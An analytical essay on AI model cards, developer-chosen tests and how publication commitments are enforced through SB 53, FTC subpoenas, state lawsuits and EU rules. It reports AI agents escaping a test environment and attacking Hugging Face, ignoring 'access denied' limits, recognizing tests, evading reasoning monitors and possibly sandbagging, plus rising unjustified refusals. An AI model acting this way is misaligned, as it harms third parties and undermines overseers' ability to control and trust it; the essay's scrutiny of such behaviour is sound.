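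Google's justification is that 3.6 Flash had no material increase over 3.1 Pro in the areas its framework covers. One of those areas is AI research, and on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, Google's table gives 3.6 Flash 63.9% and 3.1 Pro 42.6%. On a test of long software projects, 3.6 Flash scored 49% to 3.1 Pro's 12%. Google may have had internal results showing that these gains didn't carry over to its dangerous-capability tests, but the card doesn't include them. A month later, Google ran full tests on 3.7 Flash, and it passed the alert threshold for weapons, which 3.1 Pro had not. This doesn't prove that 3.6 Flash had passed it too, but it suggests that by July Google was relying too heavily on the February results.

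Relying on tests of an older model made more sense in December 2025. Google DeepMind reasoned in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) that the new model was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which the company had tested a month earlier.

Google's ordinary safety scores have a related problem, because each card compares the new model only with the previous one. The changes below, in percentage points, come from the cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash and from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026). Lower is better in every column.

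| Card | Compared with | Violations, text | Violations, several languages | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

Unjustified refusals rose four times in a row, although Google described them as low each time. If the tests were comparable, the total rise would be about 3 points, and September's worsening in other languages would cancel almost all of July's improvement. But Google warned in each card that it had improved the tests and that readers should not compare the results directly with earlier ones, so nobody outside the company can reliably add up the changes. Google could solve this by publishing each model's actual rate, or by rerunning the current tests on one fixed older model.

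A model card can reasonably refer to an earlier model's card, but it should name the exact result it relies on, repeat any alert threshold the earlier model crossed, and give the evidence that the new model is no more dangerous.

### The developer chooses the tests

A developer can publish every result accurately and still mislead readers through its choice of tests. This risk remains even when the developer explains its methods, as OpenAI did in its card for GPT-6 Astra. In one test, OpenAI used jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) designed to beat its earlier GPT models, and Astra did better than those models. OpenAI explained that the older models' low scores were to be expected, and it generated half of the attacks with a system it hadn't used in Astra's training. The result is decent evidence that Astra resists these attacks, but poor evidence of how much safer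 it is than its predecessors, because OpenAI had selected attacks that worked against them.

OpenAI also built a test after one of its models hacked Hugging Face. The test gives a model very hard hacking problems and plants easier targets in the surrounding system, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately. The test covers only two planted services, and OpenAI cautioned that it doesn't show Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of what the alignment tests could not establish. In another test, on heeding warnings such as "access denied", Astra worked around the restriction in 19% of cases, down from 64% for Sol.

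The meaning of a zero failure rate also depends on the number of trials. If a model passes 100 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 0.3%. Help Net Security reports that Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack on Gray Swan's benchmark. This is a good result, but how much it shows depends on the number of attacks.

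Developers will always have to design some of their own tests because they find new problems first. The best protection against developers choosing tests that make a model look good is for them to keep running the tests it does badly on and let outsiders add others. A fixed comparison model would also stop a company from switching between older models, as Google did with Argon.

### Models increasingly recognize tests

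A test of behavior is useful only if the model would behave the same way when it wasn't being tested. The cards of late 2026 give increasing reason to doubt this. Google DeepMind reported in August that Gemini 3.7 Flash could correctly tell when it was being tested, though it couldn't get past the test's restrictions. Mowshowitz found that Gemini 4 Argon recognized tests much more often than earlier Gemini models. In one scenario, he quotes Argon declining to hijack a compiler because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", a reason that might not apply outside a test.

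OpenAI uses a wider category, "metagaming", for a model's reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. In September, OpenAI revised the metagaming section of the Astra card to stress that its results cover only the reasoning a model puts into words. A model could recognize a test without writing anything about it. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

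The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* concludes that it is hard to be confident that a model like this is well aligned, and that OpenAI has shown only that Astra scored better than Sol. This seems right about the tests with artificial scenarios. But OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of Sol, and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. Ordinary work like this gives a model less reason to think it is being tested than an artificial scenario does.

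But OpenAI identified the misbehavior by judging the model's written reasoning, and it reported in the same card that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the improvement could therefore come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. The results for Astra's actions in the office software tests don't have this weakness, but they still have the original one.

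A model that recognizes a test could also distort capability results by deliberately doing badly on a dangerous task. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biological tests, but Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found mixed results, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model recognized the tests and deliberately did badly. That is possible, but the results may also differ because the groups ran different tests and because OpenAI had made the model quicker to refuse high-risk requests. A card that gave the prompts, refusal rates and number of attempts for each test would make it easier to choose between these explanations.

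Anthropic has also reported this behavior and, as Campsie and colleagues note, acknowledges that it can reduce confidence that a test reflects the real world. Every developer could go further and report how often a model's answers in each test suggested that it was being tested, and whether the model behaved differently in those cases. If it behaved similarly, readers could trust the result somewhat more, though the count would miss cases where the model recognized the test without mentioning it.

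### What developers may withhold, and how to mark it

Some details shouldn't be in a public card. A list of the biological questions a model answered well would show an attacker where to get help. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because later models may learn the answers in training. A company can disclose a serious finding without these details, as Google did in its August card. Google reported that some experts got usable information at every stage of two weapons scenarios, but it didn't identify the scenarios.

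The commercial case for withholding information is weaker. Competitors could learn something from a full account of a company's training data or safeguards, and according to Mowshowitz, Google kept its description of Argon's safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. But companies already have to publish a summary of training data for the European market, so a card with only one sentence about training data leaves out more than is needed to protect trade secrets. A company could name its main types of data sources and the date of its most recent data without revealing its methods.

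The larger problem is that readers usually can't tell whether a developer left out a test result or never ran the test. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It sensibly requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the full version for five years.

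When developers leave information out of a model card, they could say so at the place where it would have appeared. For a biological test, the note might read: "We ran this test on the release version on August 20. We have left out the questions because they could help an attacker. A government institute has the full results." Readers would still have to trust the company about the test's contents, but they would know that the company ran the test, when it did so, and whom to ask about it.

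## How publication commitments have been enforced

No regulator or court appears to have penalized an AI developer for publishing a model card late or not at all. Public pressure has been the main means of enforcement so far, with uneven results. Google now publishes the cards for its top models on launch day, while xAI kept publishing some of its cards late even after repeated criticism. State attorneys general have sued OpenAI, partly over its assurances about safety, and a watchdog group has twice accused the company of breaking California's SB 53. None of these disputes seems to depend on a missing model card.

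### Whether criticism changed Google's practice

Google used to allow a full model card to wait until a model's production launch. It had dropped that rule by November 2025, when it launched Gemini 3 Pro and published the model's card the same day.

Critics may deserve some credit for the change. Reporters had pressed Google about the missing card since the spring, and the British parliamentarians sent their letter less than three months before Gemini 3 Pro came out. Google doesn't seem to have said why it changed. The letter can't be the whole explanation, because the card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released shortly before the letter, already included detailed dangerous-capability results.

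New laws explain the timing at least as well. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, the EU's duties had applied to new models for three months, and Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 seven weeks earlier. SB 53 didn't require a card for Gemini 3 Pro because it wasn't yet in force, but Google had good reason to get used to meeting its deadline. A company that has to finish a safety report for European regulators around launch has also done much of the work for a public one.

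The laws don't explain how much Google published, though. SB 53 requires basic facts and some summaries, and the European report can stay private. Google may have wanted to avoid more bad press, or to match the long cards from OpenAI and Anthropic. The dates suggest that the laws had more influence on the timing and critics or competitors had more influence on the content, but nobody outside Google can confirm this.

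Google also changed its practice without promising to continue it, although the parliamentarians had asked for a timeline covering all future models. If Google released another top model without a card, critics could cite SB 53, but Google's own promises would still be as vague.

### Watchdogs and xAI's safety policy

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had an easier case against xAI because the company had set itself a deadline. In February 2025, xAI published an eight-page draft of its safety framework and gave itself three months to finalize it. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes a TechCrunch report that the Midas Project noticed the deadline had passed in May without a final version. The draft was also weak because it applied only to future models "not currently in development".

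xAI had named a date and missed it, so nobody had to argue about what "release" or "significant" meant. Even so, the company did not publish its policy until August, and there is no evidence that the complaint led it to publish sooner.

xAI then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of the new policy, according to an article in The Information that drew on company documents. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website, had spotted the violation. Stein-Perlman, who had been skeptical of the fuss over Google's late report, said it was concerning that xAI was breaking its policy "and trying to do so quietly".

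He could make this complaint only because xAI had published a policy to compare its conduct with. Watchdogs tend to catch companies that have disclosed something, because a company with no policy can't break one. Laws can correct for this by making the policy compulsory. xAI risked only embarrassment in the summer of 2025, but SB 53, which Newsom signed in the week The Information published its article, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

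The embarrassment had little lasting effect on how quickly xAI published model cards. It published the card for Grok 4.1 on launch day that November, but took at least seven weeks to publish the one for Grok 4.20 the next year.

### Compliance scores

A watchdog usually examines one broken promise at a time. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, instead checked all eight of the White House commitments for all 16 companies that had signed them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Seven of these were about public reporting, and asked whether a company reports its model's:

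- capabilities
- limitations
- appropriate uses
- inappropriate uses
- safety evaluations
- risks to society
- adversarial tests that informed the decision to deploy it

A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 of them, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

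The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which helps sell the product, and all but Apple reported inappropriate uses. OpenAI got no credit for reporting limitations or appropriate uses, although both are basic parts of a model card.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its results for individual companies imply 17%.) A company that kept its excellent security secret would score zero, so the low average may reflect secrecy as much as poor security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and note that companies had promised to publish such evidence under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting.

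The study can't show whether late cards broke the promise. It didn't score when companies published, so a card that appeared three months after its model would lose no marks for the delay. The evidence also stops at the end of 2024, so Google's 77% doesn't cover Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A high score also does not show that the commitments changed what a company did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group already worked in ways that fit the commitments. The White House had not set up a way to monitor compliance, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making future commitments report on their progress, perhaps six months later.

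The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a wider range of practices. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. The table shows some of its grades beside the scores from the White House study.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Index, overall | Index, information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | B+ |
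| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | B− |
| Google | 76.7% | C | B− |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | D− |

The three leaders scored higher on information sharing than overall, which suggests that publishing is one of the easier parts of safety to get right. Google's overall grade had not changed since the previous edition, in winter 2025, even though it was publishing model cards more promptly. xAI fell from a D to an F.

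The index also describes how companies can escape a commitment by changing it instead of breaking it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. A company can still truthfully report in a model card that its model has crossed a threshold, but the report means less if the company has since deleted its promise to respond.

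It is hard to tell whether low grades lead companies to improve. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, but American and European legal deadlines were also approaching. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index from Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015. The study found that the index helped campaigners by giving them clear, newsworthy information. The AI scorecards may also work indirectly, by giving reporters, legislators and large customers something to quote.

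### When a broken promise becomes deception

A company that breaks a voluntary promise can face legal action under American consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and the states have similar laws. Under the FTC's usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The company doesn't need to have signed a contract or intended to lie.

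The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. In 2011, it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek a fine if the company violates an order.

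The same reasoning could apply to a model card. If a developer advertises that it publishes a safety report with every major model and then launches one without a report, a hospital that chose the developer partly because of that claim could fairly say it was misled.

A case over Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been harder. Google made its promise to the White House, not in an advertisement, and the promise had no deadline. Probably few people chose Gemini because of it. A regulator might have a stronger case against Google's later statement that it was fulfilling its commitments, since that was a claim about the present. The regulator would still have to prove that the claim was false and that it mattered to consumers.

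#### The FTC's subpoenas

The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 over possible consumer protection violations. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the investigation is partly about misleading safety claims, and that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and also covers marketing materials.

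The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, because the FTC would need to compare what the companies advertised with what they did. But a subpoena doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The probe followed incidents in which the companies' models hacked into websites, and the press reports on the two subpoenas don't mention late or missing model cards.

#### The state lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) relies on safety promises that come largely from OpenAI's marketing. It quotes the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents, and argues that ChatGPT is unreliable and dangerous for children. It also objects that OpenAI's advertisements don't warn users that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI could reply that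 its system cards discuss such errors, but few parents will have read one. Eight more states sued in October, also under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

California's suit, filed on November 16, comes closer to enforcing a promise about how a company tests its models. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents were getting out, and had failed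 to follow its own internal policies.

California is seeking changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

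In its complaint, California also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. By its own count, OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general's office thinks the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

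If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to make sure their statements about testing, including those in model cards, are true. They will also have a reason to say less, because it is easier to prove that a company lied about monitoring every test than that it broke a promise to take safety seriously.

Enforcement can also discourage testing. In August, 15 other attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records and to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, until it showed that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The demand is reasonable after such an incident, but these tests supply the cybersecurity results in a model card, and a developer that stopped them for long would know less about its next model.

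### SB 53's penalties and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 lets California enforce publication more directly. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance or fails to report a serious incident, according to National Law Review. The same penalty applies if the developer doesn't follow its own safety framework. Members of the public can't sue over a missing report, but employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for raising concerns about catastrophic risk.

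The maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies the law covers. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a large developer, and the leading labs earn far more than the threshold. If publishing a model card late counted as a single violation, a company might decide that an earlier launch was worth the fine. A finding that it had broken a safety law would probably hurt the company more than the fine would.

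#### The disputed wording

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the framework requires special safeguards against such models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

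OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the card, but it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

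The two sides disagree about whether the framework always included the autonomy condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, read the relevant documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording because it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

OpenAI and The Midas Project also disagree about whether GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests of autonomy and its own experts' judgment, and has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If GPT-5.3-Codex does have that autonomy, OpenAI could lose the argument even on its own reading of the framework.

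OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule. But SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could have fixed any unclear wording that way. A company invites suspicion when it first explains a rule in the card for the model that might break it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A developer can adopt whatever safety plan it likes, as long as it describes the plan honestly and follows it.

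The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53's requirement that a large developer follow its own framework. The law separately requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a model. OpenAI published a system card with the model, and its main defense is in that card. But a developer can publish an excellent card on time and still violate the law if it released the model without the safeguards it had promised.

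#### What the attorney general has done

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have taken public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. When it subpoenaed OpenAI in September, it said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. Its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex.

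The Midas Project made a second accusation in September 2026, after OpenAI released its Astra models. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation is closer to a complaint about a missing report, though OpenAI did publish a long system card for GPT-6 Astra. There is no public sign that the attorney general has acted on the accusation.

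Grok 4.20 might have been a simpler test of the duty to publish, because SB 53 was already in force during the weeks when the model was in use without a card. If the model was above the law's computing threshold and xAI hadn't published the required information elsewhere, the card was late. Nobody seems to have brought a case over it.

Part of the difficulty may be that California is still learning how to check what companies tell it. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 entrusts developers with designing their own safety practices and lets the government verify them. They argue that the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

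### OpenAI's call for a stricter law

The Hugging Face attack exposed a larger gap in SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not apply to the attack. California's suit over it therefore relies on general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and the complaint's caption doesn't cite SB 53.

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

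Critics were suspicious of the timing because OpenAI had lobbied against the law the year before and was asking for a tougher version a month after its own models had broken out. Calvin welcomed the specific request, since many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release, but he called OpenAI's statement about supporting SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, complained that companies deplored an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules. Some of those now calling for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

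In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said new monitoring duties could become a "moat" that protects established companies. He said smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it warned Newsom that early-stage companies often can't afford to comply.

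The objection that SB 53 protects large AI companies from smaller competitors seems weak, because the law's computing and revenue thresholds exempt small companies from its heaviest duties. The objection would be more serious if California lowered those thresholds or other states copied the rules without them. Kimura himself acknowledged that the new rules might help OpenAI and still be necessary.

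OpenAI's two proposals address dangers that arise before a model is released, and neither would change the deadline for a model card or the penalty for missing it. OpenAI didn't say whether it would monitor its models during training if the state failed to act. It made the request in the last days of the legislative session, so lawmakers had very little time to consider it.

### Challenges to disclosure laws

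A court could also weaken the duty to publish. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Model cards are weakest on this subject. xAI argued that its datasets are valuable because they are secret, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

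One of xAI's claims is that the state takes a company's property without paying for it when it forces the company to reveal a trade secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the claim gains some force because AB 2013 covers models released as far back as January 2022, before developers knew they would have to disclose anything. But xAI would have to show that a summary of its training data reveals trade secrets, and OpenAI and Anthropic have posted very general summaries without apparent difficulty. The claim would be weaker still against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

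xAI's free-speech claim is a bigger threat to model cards. American courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and non-controversial information". xAI wants them to confine that rule to preventing deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this would call SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into question, along with many financial, environmental and health disclosures.

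SB 53 might be open to challenge even under the existing rule. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation, partly because the reports called for opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that its assessment of a catastrophic risk is also an opinion, though it would be hard to argue this about a fact such as a model's release date.

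A federal judge refused to block California's AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit continues, and xAI appealed, as Simpson reports in *xAI v. Bonta*. The law has no penalty of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which it is now using against OpenAI.

The federal government could also override state disclosure laws. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, from the California Attorney General's Office, describes a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, a similar provision in a defense bill, and an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission. Attorneys general from 36 states opposed the provision in the defense bill. None of these efforts has stopped SB 53. If one succeeded but applied only to laws about AI, states could still sue over misleading safety claims, but they could no longer sue over a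 missing report, which is a simpler case to make.

### Europe's larger fines

The European Commission can impose much larger penalties than California. Under the EU AI Act, it can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Through its AI Office, the Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

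The European Commission gained the power to fine model developers only in August 2026, and it does not appear to have used it yet. If it does fine a developer, it is more likely to be for failing to give the AI Office what it needs than for failing to publish a model card, which European rules don't generally require.
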